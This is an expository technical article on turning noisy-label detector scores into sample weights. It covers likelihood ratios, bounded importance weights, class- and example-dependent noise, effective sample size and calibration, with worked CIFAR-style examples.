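# Turning noisy detector scores into bounded sample weights for training on corrupted data

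## Suspect training examples, detector scores and sample weights

Sample weighting is a technique for training a machine learning model on data that contain errors. In supervised training, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "dog", and training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. If some labels are wrong, the model learns those errors too. A detector can score how suspect each example is, and training can then multiply the example's influence by a weight that depends on the score.

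Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs in ten classes of 1,000 each, six of animals and four of vehicles, and 2,000 of the photographs have the wrong label. Those 2,000 are the corrupted examples, the other 8,000 are clean, and the corruption rate ε is 0.2. Error rates of this size are realistic. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Individual workers mislabeled about 18% of the images, and a majority vote among three workers was wrong for 9%.

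A label can be called wrong only relative to some reference, and sometimes there is no good one. For example, CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, contains photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) propose counting a label as wrong when its true probability, given the input, falls below some threshold. They concede that this definition may be poorly suited to applications where rare cases matter most.

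### Three forms of label noise

Label noise is the process that produces the wrong labels, and its three forms differ in what the chance of an error depends on.

Under uniform noise, every photograph has the same 20% chance of a wrong label, which is equally likely to be any of the nine other classes. Under class-dependent noise, each class has its own flip rate ρ. If the flip rate is 30% for animals and 5% for vehicles, the set still has 2,000 wrong labels, but 1,800 of them are on animals. Under example-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies with the photograph. If workers mislabel 60% of 2,000 blurred photographs and 10% of the 8,000 sharp ones, the total is again 2,000. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistical names for the three forms: noise completely at random, at random, and not at random.

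Uniform noise is the most forgiving of these. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why for problems with two classes. Suppose a model's true error rate is r and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. The model then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

With ε = 0.2, a model with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 26%. As long as ε is below one half, the more accurate model disagrees with fewer labels. Given enough data, a learner could therefore pick the model that disagrees least with the noisy labels, without using weights.

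Practice differs from this in two ways. First, data are finite, and a large neural network can memorise wrong labels one by one instead of averaging over them. Second, error rates vary between inputs. In a two-class problem, if more than half the labels on blurred photographs are wrong, the noisy labels favour the wrong answer for those photographs, however many there are. Theorists therefore often assume an error rate below one half for every input. The usual condition for class-dependent noise is weaker. The two flip rates must sum to less than 1, so most members of one class can carry the wrong label.

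Human labeling errors are example-dependent, at least on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each true class into five clusters of similar appearance and compared the human errors in each cluster with artificial noise that had the same class-to-class rates. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two were alike. Ordinary training reached 92.9% accuracy with clean labels and 77.7% with a deliberately bad selection of the human labels, 40% of which were wrong. With artificial noise at matching class-to-class rates, it did 9 percentage points better than with the human errors. Most of the noise-resistant methods they tried on CIFAR-10 also did better with the artificial noise, so success on artificially flipped labels may overstate how well a method copes with real errors.

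Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for deliberate sabotage, in which an adversary inspects the data set and chooses which examples to alter. Such an adversary can do far more damage than accidental corruption with the same number of flips.

### What a detector outputs

A detector is any procedure that gives each training example a number, the detector score s. Many detectors compute the score from a classifier trained on the suspect data, assuming that wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones. For each example, the classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Two scores come almost directly from these outputs.

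One detector score is the loss on the given label, −ln p, where p is the classifier's probability for that label. Suppose a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.02 and "bird" 0.90. The loss is 3.9. If a second photograph is correctly labelled "dog" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05. Methods that select "small-loss" examples treat the second photograph as clean and the first as suspect.

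The other score is the margin, which is the logit of the given label minus the largest logit among the other labels. Under softmax, this equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, so the mislabelled bird has a margin of ln(0.02/0.90) = −3.8. The two scores can disagree because the margin, unlike the loss, depends on whether the classifier strongly favours one alternative. Two photographs whose given labels both receive a probability of 0.30 have the same loss, 1.2. If the remaining 0.70 goes to a single other label, the margin is −0.85, but if it is spread evenly over nine, the margin is +1.35.

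Both scores depend on when they are measured, because a classifier that has memorised a wrong label gives it a high probability. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, give the example of a bird photograph labelled "dog". Training on that photograph pushes the network towards predicting "dog" for it, while training on correctly labelled birds pushes the network towards "bird". For much of training, the correctly labelled birds have the stronger effect. The method therefore averages the margin over the course of training and stops before the network has time to memorise the wrong label. An average margin of zero still doesn't cleanly separate correct labels from wrong ones. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the clean examples had a negative average margin. The main weakness of such detectors is that they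 confuse hard examples with mislabelled ones. Benchmarks are needed to determine which of the many available scores ranks examples best.

Here, **a higher score always means that the example is more likely clean**, so the loss enters with a minus sign and the margin enters as defined above. Papers differ on this convention. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025), for instance, defines both scores so that a higher number means a more suspect example.

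The likelihood ratio, L = p(s | clean) / p(s | corrupted), is the frequency of a score among clean examples divided by its frequency among corrupted ones, so a value above 1 is evidence that the example is clean. Together with the corruption rate ε, it gives the clean probability, c = (1 − ε)L / ((1 − ε)L + ε). The table applies both formulas to the 10,000 photographs, using invented counts for three bands of scores. The next paragraphs discuss the weights in its last three columns.

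| Score band | Clean | Corrupted | L | c | Strict filter | Loose filter | Graded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,200 | 200 | 9 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 400 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Low | 400 | 1,400 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Clean photographs outnumber corrupted ones four to one overall. A corrupted photograph is four times as likely as a clean one to score in the middle band, so half the photographs in that band are clean.

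### The weighted objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n examples. Weighted training gives each example i a sample weight wᵢ ≥ 0 and minimises

(1/n) × Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ),

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i with its given, possibly wrong, label. Setting every weight to 1 recovers ordinary training. Setting the weight to 1 for scores above a threshold and to 0 for the rest recovers filtering, which deletes the suspect examples. Anything in between is a graded weight. At each training step a weight of 0.1 shrinks an example's pull on the parameters to a tenth. It does not change the direction of the pull, and a bird labelled "dog" still draws the model towards "dog", only more weakly.

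Filtering is a strong baseline for graded weights. Pleiss and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. The same network had a test error of 25.0% when trained on the full noisy set, 9.8% after their filter, and 9.0% when trained only on the examples known to be clean. On CIFAR-100, the error was slightly lower with the filter than with only the clean examples, at 34.5% against 35.5%. However, the noise in these tests was uniform, and wrong labels are easier to detect when they are unrelated to the right ones.

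A filter discards clean examples along with the errors. The strict filter in the table leaves only 2.7% wrong labels among the 7,400 photographs it keeps, but it discards 800 clean ones. Losing them does little harm if similar photographs remain, but George and colleagues point out that it does real harm if they come from a sparse region of the data, where a detector is most likely to mistake unusual examples for wrong ones. Chibane and colleagues give a toy case with two classes, one with only 10% of the examples, and five wrong labels in each. A detector based on a classifier's raw confidence gave its lowest scores to the small class. A filter that relies on such scores can delete most of the small class while leaving the errors in the large one.

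A graded weight can reflect how doubtful an example is. If 300 of the clean photographs in the low band are the set's only pictures of an uncommon dog breed, either filter in the table removes the breed entirely. The graded weights keep it, at the strength of 30 ordinary photographs. They also avoid the jump at a threshold, where a tiny difference in score decides whether an example counts fully or not at all.

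However, corrupted photographs hold 6.8% of the total weight under the graded weights, compared with 2.7% under the strict filter and 7.3% under the loose one. The low band adds 40 units of clean weight and 140 of corrupted weight, which is worthwhile only if those clean photographs teach the model something it cannot learn from the rest of the data. Graded weights also require a more informative detector score. George and colleagues observe that a score need only rank the examples correctly to split a data set in two. To assign a weight to every example, the size of the score must also be meaningful, so a detector with a perfect ranking can still yield bad weights.

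### Effective sample size

Unequal weights have a further cost: they make the data set smaller in effect. The usual measure is the effective sample size, or ESS, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) traces to a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

It expresses how many equally weighted examples the weighted set is worth. Two cases from the 10,000 photographs:

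- 8,000 weights of 1 and 2,000 weights of 0: ESS = 8,000² / 8,000 = 8,000.
- 100 weights of 50 and 9,900 weights of 1: ESS = 14,900² / 259,900 ≈ 854.

In the second case no data is missing, but 1% of the photographs dominate the rest, and the ESS is less than a tenth of the number of photographs. Large weights lower the ESS far more readily than small ones. The graded weights in the table, which are all at most 1, have an ESS of about 8,360. Multiplying all weights by the same constant doesn't change the ESS, so only their relative sizes matter.

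*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) gives an upper bound on how far a model's error on new data can exceed its weighted training error. The bound is proportional to one over the square root of ESS/n, so it doubles if the ratio falls from 1 to a quarter. The theorem assumes that the correct weights are known and that only the mix of inputs differs between training and use, so for wrong labels it is only a reason to watch the ESS.

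A high ESS does not show that the weights are good. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) stresses that the formula uses only the weights. Ordinary training on the 10,000 photographs has the largest possible ESS, 10,000, even though it gives all 2,000 errors full weight. A filter that deleted 2,000 clean photographs and kept every corrupted one would have an ESS of 8,000, the same as a perfect filter.

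The graded weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 were guesses. What should the weights be if the aim is to get the model that clean data would have produced? How can we estimate them when a real data set doesn't come with counts of the clean and corrupted examples in each band? And how can we tell whether the weighting worked when the test labels may contain the same errors as the training labels?

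## Derivation: the weight that recovers training on clean data

Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. If a survey reaches half as many young people as it should, counting each young respondent twice corrects its averages. The same idea applies to a training loss. Write z for an example, meaning an input together with its label, p(z) for its density in the clean distribution, and q(z) for its density in the observed data. For any model, the average loss on clean data is

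∫ p(z) ℓ(z) dz = ∫ q(z) × [p(z)/q(z)] × ℓ(z) dz.

The factor in brackets is the importance weight, w(z) = p(z)/q(z). Given enough data, training with these weights minimises the same function as unweighted training on clean data. The only condition is that q(z) must be positive wherever p(z) is, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of example that never appears in the observed data.

### Corruption as a mixture

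In the simplest model, each observed example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some corrupted distribution r(z) with probability ε. The observed density is then a mixture:

q(z) = (1 − ε) p(z) + ε r(z).

Dividing p(z) by this mixture, and then dividing the numerator and denominator by p(z), gives

w(z) = 1 / ((1 − ε) + ε/L),

where L = p(z)/r(z). This L compares whole examples, whereas a detector supplies the likelihood ratio of a score. The two agree if the score preserves all the evidence in the example about whether it is clean, and the derivation assumes this for now. Substituting the clean probability, c = (1 − ε)L / ((1 − ε)L + ε), turns the weight into

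w = c / (1 − ε).

The correct weight is the clean probability times a constant. For ε = 0.2 it takes these values:

| Likelihood ratio L | Clean probability c | Correct weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 1.220 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 1.247 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 | 1.250 |

The weight barely increases above L = 10 and never exceeds 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.25 here, because no amount of evidence can make a photograph count for more than one known to be clean. If a perfect detector removed all 2,000 mislabeled photographs from the 10,000, the remaining 8,000 would have to represent 10,000, so each would count 1.25 times.

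The raw ratio L has no such limit, and using it as a weight is a mistake. An example with L = 1,000 would count a hundred times as much as one with L = 10, although the correct weights differ by only 2.5%. In the three score bands of the earlier table, L was 9, 0.25 and 0.07. Using those values as weights would give the high band 99.5% of the total weight, although it contains only 90% of the clean photographs. The raw ratio is the correct weight only when ε = 1, meaning the training set has no clean examples.

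In statistics, the same bounded formula is called the relative density ratio. A ratio of two densities is hard to estimate where the denominator is close to zero, so *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) puts a blend of the two densities in the denominator. In the notation of *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021), with α for the share of the numerator's density in the blend, the relative ratio is p/(αp + (1 − α)r), which never exceeds 1/α. Setting α = 1 − ε gives exactly the weight above. The 2011 paper tested its estimator on samples of 300 points from simple distributions. In some cases the raw ratio went to infinity, while the relative ratio with α = 0.5 stayed below 2, and the estimates tended to improve as α grew. In that paper α is chosen freely for stability, whereas the corruption rate determines it for a corrupted training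 set, where the bounded ratio is the exact weight.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) converts the bounded ratio back to the raw one. In the symbols used here, L = εw / (1 − (1 − ε)w). This conversion is very sensitive near the weight's limit, where a change of 0.003 in the weight, from 1.247 to 1.250, corresponds to a tenfold change in L. A detector whose likelihood ratios are wrong by a factor of ten at the clean end therefore still produces nearly the right weights there. An error of the same size at the suspect end has a large effect, since moving L from 0.1 to 1 nearly triples the weight.

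The constant 1/(1 − ε) can be dropped because it only rescales the whole loss and doesn't move the minimum. The weight is then c alone, which is at most 1. The derivation recovers the distribution of the examples that escaped corruption. This matches the original distribution only if every example was equally likely to be corrupted, as the mixture assumes. If animal examples are corrupted more often than vehicle examples, the remaining clean examples contain too few animals.

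### Flip rates that depend on the class

*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) solves this case for two classes. Let η be the probability that an input x truly belongs to class y, and let π be the probability that it carries the label y in the noisy data. Flipping labels does not change the inputs, so the density of x is the same under p and q and cancels in the ratio p/q. The weight for an example with label y is therefore η/π.

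An input can carry the label y in two ways. Either it belongs to y and kept its label, or it belongs to the other class and its label flipped. With ρ_y for the flip rate of class y and ρ_other for that of the other class,

π = (1 − ρ_y)η + ρ_other(1 − η) = (1 − ρ_y − ρ_other)η + ρ_other.

Solving for η and dividing by π gives Liu and Tao's formula:

w = (π − ρ_other) / ((1 − ρ_y − ρ_other) π).

The right-hand side depends only on the noisy data and the flip rates, so the formula requires no clean labels. It assumes that labels flip independently, at rates that depend only on the true class and sum to less than 1.

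The link to the clean probability follows from Bayes' rule. An example with label y is clean if it belongs to y and kept its label, so c = (1 − ρ_y)η/π, and the weight is

w = c / (1 − ρ_y).

This is the mixture result with the overall corruption rate replaced by the flip rate of the observed class, which matters when the rates differ between classes. In the earlier example of 6,000 animals and 4,000 vehicles, suppose the only labels are "animal" and "vehicle", and 30% of the animals and 5% of the vehicles have their labels flipped. A perfect detector leaves 4,200 correctly labelled animals and 3,800 correctly labelled vehicles. Dividing both by 0.8, the overall fraction of correct labels, makes them count as 5,250 and 4,750. Dividing by 0.7 for animals and 0.95 for vehicles restores the original 6,000 and 4,000.

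For more than two classes, the flip rates form a transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) restates the derivation for this case. The weight is still the clean probability of the given label divided by its noisy probability, which is computed from the clean class probabilities using T.

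Surrogate losses are the smooth functions that training minimises in place of the number of errors. In their main theorem, Liu and Tao prove that any surrogate loss designed for clean data also works with class-dependent flips when multiplied by these weights. If the estimates of π and of the flip rates are accurate, the learned classifier approaches the best one for clean data at the same rate as in ordinary training. Correct weights are never negative, so a convex loss stays convex and has no separate local minima in which training could get stuck. An earlier correction, which replaced the loss with an unbiased estimate of the clean one, could lose convexity.

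A second result bounds the gap between the weighted training loss and the average loss on clean data. The bound includes a term that grows with the flexibility of the model class and is multiplied by the largest weight. For two classes with equal flip rates ρ, the largest weight is 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1.25 at a rate of 20% and 1.67 at 40%. With the correct weights, even heavy noise would loosen the bound fairly little.

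### Estimated probabilities and impossible weights

In practice π is an estimate, and the formula is sensitive to errors in it. With a flip rate of 0.2 in both directions, the weight works out as follows:

| Estimated probability of the given label | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.67 |

The last row is impossible. Even a photograph that is certainly a vehicle has a 20% chance of carrying the label "animal", so the true probability cannot fall below 0.2. A value of 0.1 means the estimate of π or of the flip rate is wrong. By the same argument, the probability cannot exceed 0.8, so a weight above 1.25 is also a sign of error. A negative weight is worse than an inaccurate positive one, because minimising the weighted loss then increases the loss on that example, and the usual classification loss has no upper limit.

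Errors also distort the weights most for suspect examples, the ones weighting is supposed to handle. Lowering an estimate from 0.80 to 0.75 reduces the weight only from 1.25 to 1.22, but lowering it from 0.30 to 0.25 reduces it from 0.56 to 0.33. This sensitivity grows with the noise. At flip rates of 0.4, the probabilities range only from 0.4 (certainly wrong) to 0.6 (certainly right), so an error of 0.1 can turn a weight of 1 into 0.

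The obvious way to estimate π is to train a classifier on the noisy labels and use its predicted probabilities. Liu and Tao tried this and remark that it "did not perform well", without giving the results. They suggest that the assumed form of the probabilities may not fit. Label flips make a poor fit likely, because the true noisy probability levels off at 0.2 and 0.8, whereas a linear logistic regression approaches 0 and 1 for inputs far from the boundary, which produces values like 0.1. Liu and Tao used a density-ratio estimator instead, but they still conclude that all their methods depend crucially on the accuracy of this estimate.

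We can get the flip rates from the same estimate of π. Since π equals ρ_other plus a term that is never negative, its minimum over all inputs is ρ_other, as long as some input certainly belongs to the other class. In other words, we check how often the clearest vehicles are labeled "animal". Later work calls such inputs anchor points. On a diabetes data set with true flip rates of 0% and 40%, the minimum gave average estimates of 3% and 40%, while choosing the rates by cross-validation gave 29% and 21%. On a heart-disease data set with 270 examples and true rates of 20% and 20%, the estimates were 12% and 13%. Taking the minimum over the training examples also rules out negative weights on them, since no estimate can lie below the smallest one. We then lose negative weights as a sign of bad estimates, though the estimates may be just as wrong.

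Liu and Tao give a second formula, based on how often each observed label is wrong, and report that it also performed badly. The formula itself is a more likely cause than the one they suggest, which is that the error rates were hard to estimate. Its derivation replaces the probability that a label is right for a particular input with the average for all examples with that label. With balanced classes and flip rates of 20%, the resulting weight is 0.6 + 0.2/π, where π is the probability of the observed label given the input. The weight is 0.85 when π is 0.8 and 1.6 when π is 0.2. The correct weights are 1.25 and 0, so the second formula gives more weight to the wrong labels.

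### How the weights performed

To test the first formula, Liu and Tao flipped training labels in six small data sets at three pairs of rates: 20% and 20%, 30% and 10%, and 40% and 40%. They repeated each test on ten random splits. The table gives the accuracy of four standard classifiers, in percent, averaged over the 18 settings.

| Classifier | No weights | Weights, flip rates from the minimum | Weights, flip rates from cross-validation |
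|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, hinge loss | 75.0 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| Kernel, logistic loss | 71.8 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| Linear, hinge loss | 75.0 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| Linear, logistic loss | 75.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

The average gains are consistent but small, between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, and individual results vary widely. For the kernel classifier with hinge loss and cross-validated rates, weighting raised accuracy from 57.9% to 68.8% on breast cancer data with 40% of labels flipped, but lowered it from 87.2% to 81.9% on thyroid data with flip rates of 30% and 10%. Weighting also had less to correct in two of the three noise settings, because the noise was symmetric and the most accurate model already disagrees least with the noisy labels.

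Cross-validated flip rates gave the best average accuracy, even though cross-validation was much worse at recovering the true rates in Liu and Tao's comparison of the two methods. Cross-validation selected the rates that gave the highest accuracy on held-out data, so they acted as tuning parameters. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that the weights were close to their theoretical values.

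Neural networks normally use softmax outputs as the probabilities, which is the plain approach that Liu and Tao rejected. In a course project, *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on small clothing images in four classes, with 30% of the images given the label of a neighbouring class. With the true transition matrix, a ResNet-18 image classifier reached 95.0% without weights and 95.8% with them. Forward correction, which uses no weights and instead passes the model's predictions through the matrix before comparing them with the noisy labels, reached 96.2%. At a higher noise level, all three were within one point of each other, and results varied about as much between runs. In another course project, *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels*, Díaz and Steele (2021) found that weighting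 did better on one version of the clothing data and slightly worse on another, but they used different networks for the two methods.

These implementations are circular because the network being trained also supplies the probabilities. If it memorises a wrong label and assigns it a probability close to 1, the formula returns a weight close to the largest possible, which is 1/0.7 = 1.43 in the example with 30% flips. Liu, Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that inaccurate confidence estimates may have over-emphasised some mislabelled examples.

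Anchor points can also be missing. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) starts from approximate anchor points and adjusts the transition matrix during training, a method known as T-revision. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) estimates the matrix without them, and includes tests on data from which the most likely anchor points had been removed (40% of the images for handwritten digits). T-revision's adjustment can bring back impossible weights, because the adjusted matrix may contain negative entries, which can make the denominator of the weight negative. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran standard T-revision, the loss became negative and training failed. They stabilised the method by shrinking the adjustment to a hundredth of its size and setting negative entries to zero. The resulting matrix had an error of 4.69%,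 compared with 4.75% for an average of ten plain anchor-point estimates, so the reduced adjustment made little difference.

### Noise that depends on the example

The formula c/(1 − ρ_y) divides by one number per class. When the chance of an error varies between inputs, the divisor must vary too, and the weight becomes

w = c / (1 − ρ_y(x)),

where ρ_y(x) is the flip rate for members of class y that look like x. An equivalent relation appears in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* by Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), whose "confidence score" is the clean probability c.

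Using c alone as the weight underrepresents groups with more wrong labels. Of the 2,000 blurred photographs with 60% wrong labels and the 8,000 sharp ones with 10%, a perfect detector keeps 800 blurred and 7,200 sharp, so the blurred ones hold 10% of the weight although they make up 20% of the data. Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change these shares. The correct weights are 1/0.4 = 2.5 for a clean blurred photograph and 1/0.9 = 1.11 for a clean sharp one, which restore the group totals to 2,000 and 8,000.

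The limit of 1/(1 − ε) no longer holds. The weight of 2.5 is twice the 1.25 that the overall corruption rate would allow, and the weight grows without bound as the local flip rate approaches 1, although it can be capped separately to limit the variance of training. The correct weight is also no longer a monotone function of the clean probability c. A blurred photograph with c = 0.6 should have a weight of 1.5, while a sharp one with c = 0.99 should have a weight of 1.1.

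Berthon and colleagues show the under-weighting with a toy problem of three concentric rings, in which wrong labels become more common towards the top and average 40%. They trained a network only on the examples with the smallest losses. After ten passes through the data, the selected half came mostly from the cleaner lower region. A flexible model with plenty of data may still learn the right answer at the top from the few clean labels there. With limited data, the model is trained worst where wrong labels were most common.

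Finding the right divisor is hard. Berthon and colleagues consider importance weighting impractical for this kind of noise because it requires the clean class probabilities, which the model is supposed to learn. Their method takes confidence scores as given, alternates between estimating each example's flip rate and training the classifier, and then applies a forward correction. *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2021) simplifies the problem by learning a single confidence value for each example. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) uses upper bounds on the flip rates to select examples whose labels match those of the best possible classifier for clean data. It then corrects for the bias of that selection with importance weights, and discusses why a small share of the data needs fresh labels.

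A simpler repair works if the noisy regions are easy to identify and the flip rate within a region doesn't depend on the class. The average clean probability in a region is then one minus its flip rate, and dividing each weight by that average gives every region a total weight equal to its number of examples. For the blurred photographs the average is 0.4, and dividing by it gives the correct 2.5. The clean probabilities must be accurate within each region, not just over the whole data set.

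### Weights that see only the score

So far we have assumed that the score contains all the evidence in the example. A real detector can give clean and corrupted examples the same score, and then they get the same weight.

In the earlier table, c was 0.97, 0.50 and 0.22 in the high, middle and low bands. Dividing by 0.8 gives weights of 1.22, 0.63 and 0.28, in place of the guessed 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The three bands then hold 90%, 5% and 5% of the total weight, the same shares as among the clean photographs. Because the weights depend only on the score, they correct the distribution of scores but don't change the mix of clean and corrupted photographs within each band. Corrupted photographs still hold 8.8% of the weight, more than the 6.8% they held under the guessed weights.

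The size of the remaining error follows from a short calculation. Let A be 1 for a clean example and 0 for a corrupted one. The average loss on clean examples is E[Aℓ]/(1 − ε), and the weighted loss is E[c(s)ℓ]/(1 − ε), where c(s) is the average of A among examples with score s. Subtracting the first from the second, one score at a time, gives

weighted risk − clean risk = −E[Cov(A, ℓ | s)] / (1 − ε).

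When corrupted examples have higher losses than clean ones with the same score, the covariance is negative and the weighted risk is too high. At a given score, the excess before division by 1 − ε is c(1 − c) times the difference between the two average losses.

Take a score band in which 70% of the examples are clean, with an average loss of 0.2 for the clean examples and 2.0 for the corrupted ones. Before the common division by 1 − ε:

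- The clean examples should contribute 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
- The weighted loss contributes 0.7 × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2.0) = 0.518.

The contribution is 3.7 times what it should be, even though the clean probability of 0.7 is correct. With c = 0.95 and the same losses, it would still be 45% too large. This excess would not move the minimum if it were constant, but it shrinks as the model fits the wrong labels, so minimising the weighted loss still pulls the model towards them.

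A detector therefore needs both good calibration and discrimination, the ability to give clean and corrupted examples different scores. A detector that gave all 10,000 photographs the same score, with a stated clean probability of 0.8, would be perfectly calibrated, but all its weights would be 1, which is ordinary training. *Beyond calibration* (2022) studies the same gap in classifiers through grouping loss, which measures how much the true probabilities vary among inputs with the same confidence. It constructs classifiers that are accurate and calibrated but still have a high grouping loss. Recalibrating a detector changes the probability attached to each score, so it cannot separate examples that share a score.

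Score-only weights can still be useful. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the current loss as the score. At each training step, the method adjusts the weights so that the losses in a batch of training examples match those in a batch from a trusted set. The experiments used ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 40% uniform label noise and 20,000 trusted images. Accuracy was 57.7% without weights and between 63.3% and 65.9% with them, depending on how the method measured the match. Training on the trusted images alone gave 11.6%.

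If the loss itself is the score, examples with the same score have the same loss, so the covariance in the formula is zero and correctly estimated weights make the weighted loss equal the clean loss at the current parameters. But training follows the gradient, and when the gradient replaces the loss in the formula, the covariance can be nonzero because examples with the same loss can have different gradients. For example, a bird labelled "dog" and an unusual but correctly labelled dog can both have a loss of 1.2 and so receive the same weight, even though the bird's gradient moves the model toward the wrong label.

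## Calibration studies: from a raw score to a likelihood ratio

The weights derived above depend on the likelihood ratio L, but a detector outputs a loss, a margin or some other number on its own scale. Calibration converts that number into a likelihood ratio. Most methods learn the conversion from a calibration set, examples that someone has checked and marked as clean or corrupted.

A likelihood ratio L is calibrated if it matches the observed frequencies, so L = 4 should turn up four times as often among clean examples as among corrupted ones. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) shows that if ln L for a calibrated detector is normally distributed with mean μ among clean examples, it must be normally distributed with mean −μ among corrupted ones, and both variances must equal 2μ. Suppose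 the two means are 4 and −4 but the variance is 16 instead of 8. The detector is then overconfident, and halving every ln L would calibrate it.

### When a score keeps all the evidence

The derivation assumed that a score preserves all the evidence in an example. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2016), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, prove that this holds if the score is a strictly monotone function of the true likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio of the score then equals that of the full data. The paper addresses a problem in particle physics, where a simulator can generate collisions under a given theory but cannot compute the probability of a particular collision. It replaces the many measurements of each collision with a single classifier score.

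Under that condition, all examples with the same score share one likelihood ratio, r. Each is r times as dense among clean examples as among corrupted ones, so their total density is also r times as large among clean examples. This proof requires only that examples with equal scores have equal ratios. Some of the calibration methods below also rely on monotonicity, which means that a higher score is stronger evidence.

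A classifier can therefore be badly overconfident and still yield exact likelihood ratios, as long as it ranks the examples correctly, so Cranmer and colleagues expect calibration to be more robust than computing a ratio directly from the probability the classifier outputs. They also warn that decision trees trained on little data output step functions, which give the same score to examples with different likelihood ratios.

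In that case calibration gives evidence that is correct on average but less informative. The middle band of the 10,000 photographs held 400 clean and 400 corrupted ones, so L was 0.25. Suppose half the photographs in the band are blurred (80 clean, 320 corrupted) and half are sharp (320 clean, 80 corrupted). The true ratios are then 0.06 for the blurred photographs and 1 for the sharp ones, giving clean probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The calibrated score gives 0.5 for both, which is correct only for the band as a whole.

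### Histograms, fitted curves and mixtures

The simplest estimator is a histogram, which sorts the checked examples into score bands and divides the fraction of clean examples that fall in each band by the fraction of corrupted examples that do. If a calibration set has 400 clean and 100 corrupted photographs, and 20 of each fall in the middle band, then L = (20/400)/(20/100) = 0.25. With so few photographs in the band, the 95% confidence interval for L runs from about 0.14 to 0.45. At a corruption rate of 20%, that interval corresponds to a clean probability between 0.36 and 0.64. Wider bands reduce this uncertainty but combine examples with different likelihood ratios.

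Fitted densities replace the counts with smooth curves, one for the clean scores and one for the corrupted scores, and L is the height of the first curve divided by the height of the second. If both curves are normal with the same variance, ln L is a straight line in the score. If the variances differ, ln L is a parabola, so L can reverse direction as the score changes. *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, by Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), describes software for speaker recognition, where the two groups are recordings of the target speaker and of other people. One of its synthetic examples uses normal distributions with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for the target speaker, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the others. If we substitute clean examples for the target speaker and corrupted examples for the others, L falls to 0.11 as the score drops to −1, then rises to 45 at a score of −5. If real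 clean scores lack this long lower tail, the fitted curves would make the most suspect examples appear almost certainly clean.

A two-component mixture needs no checked labels. It assumes that the losses of the whole training set come from two overlapping distributions, a low one for clean examples and a high one for corrupted ones. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, starts from a rough guess for the two curves and then repeats two steps:

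1. Compute each example's clean probability from the current curves and the current corruption rate.
2. Refit both curves and the corruption rate, counting each example towards the clean curve in proportion to its clean probability and towards the corrupted curve with the remainder.

Suppose the procedure fits a normal curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.3 for clean examples and one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for corrupted examples, and estimates a corruption rate of 20%. An example with a loss of 1.2 then has L = 0.19 and a 0.43 probability of being clean.

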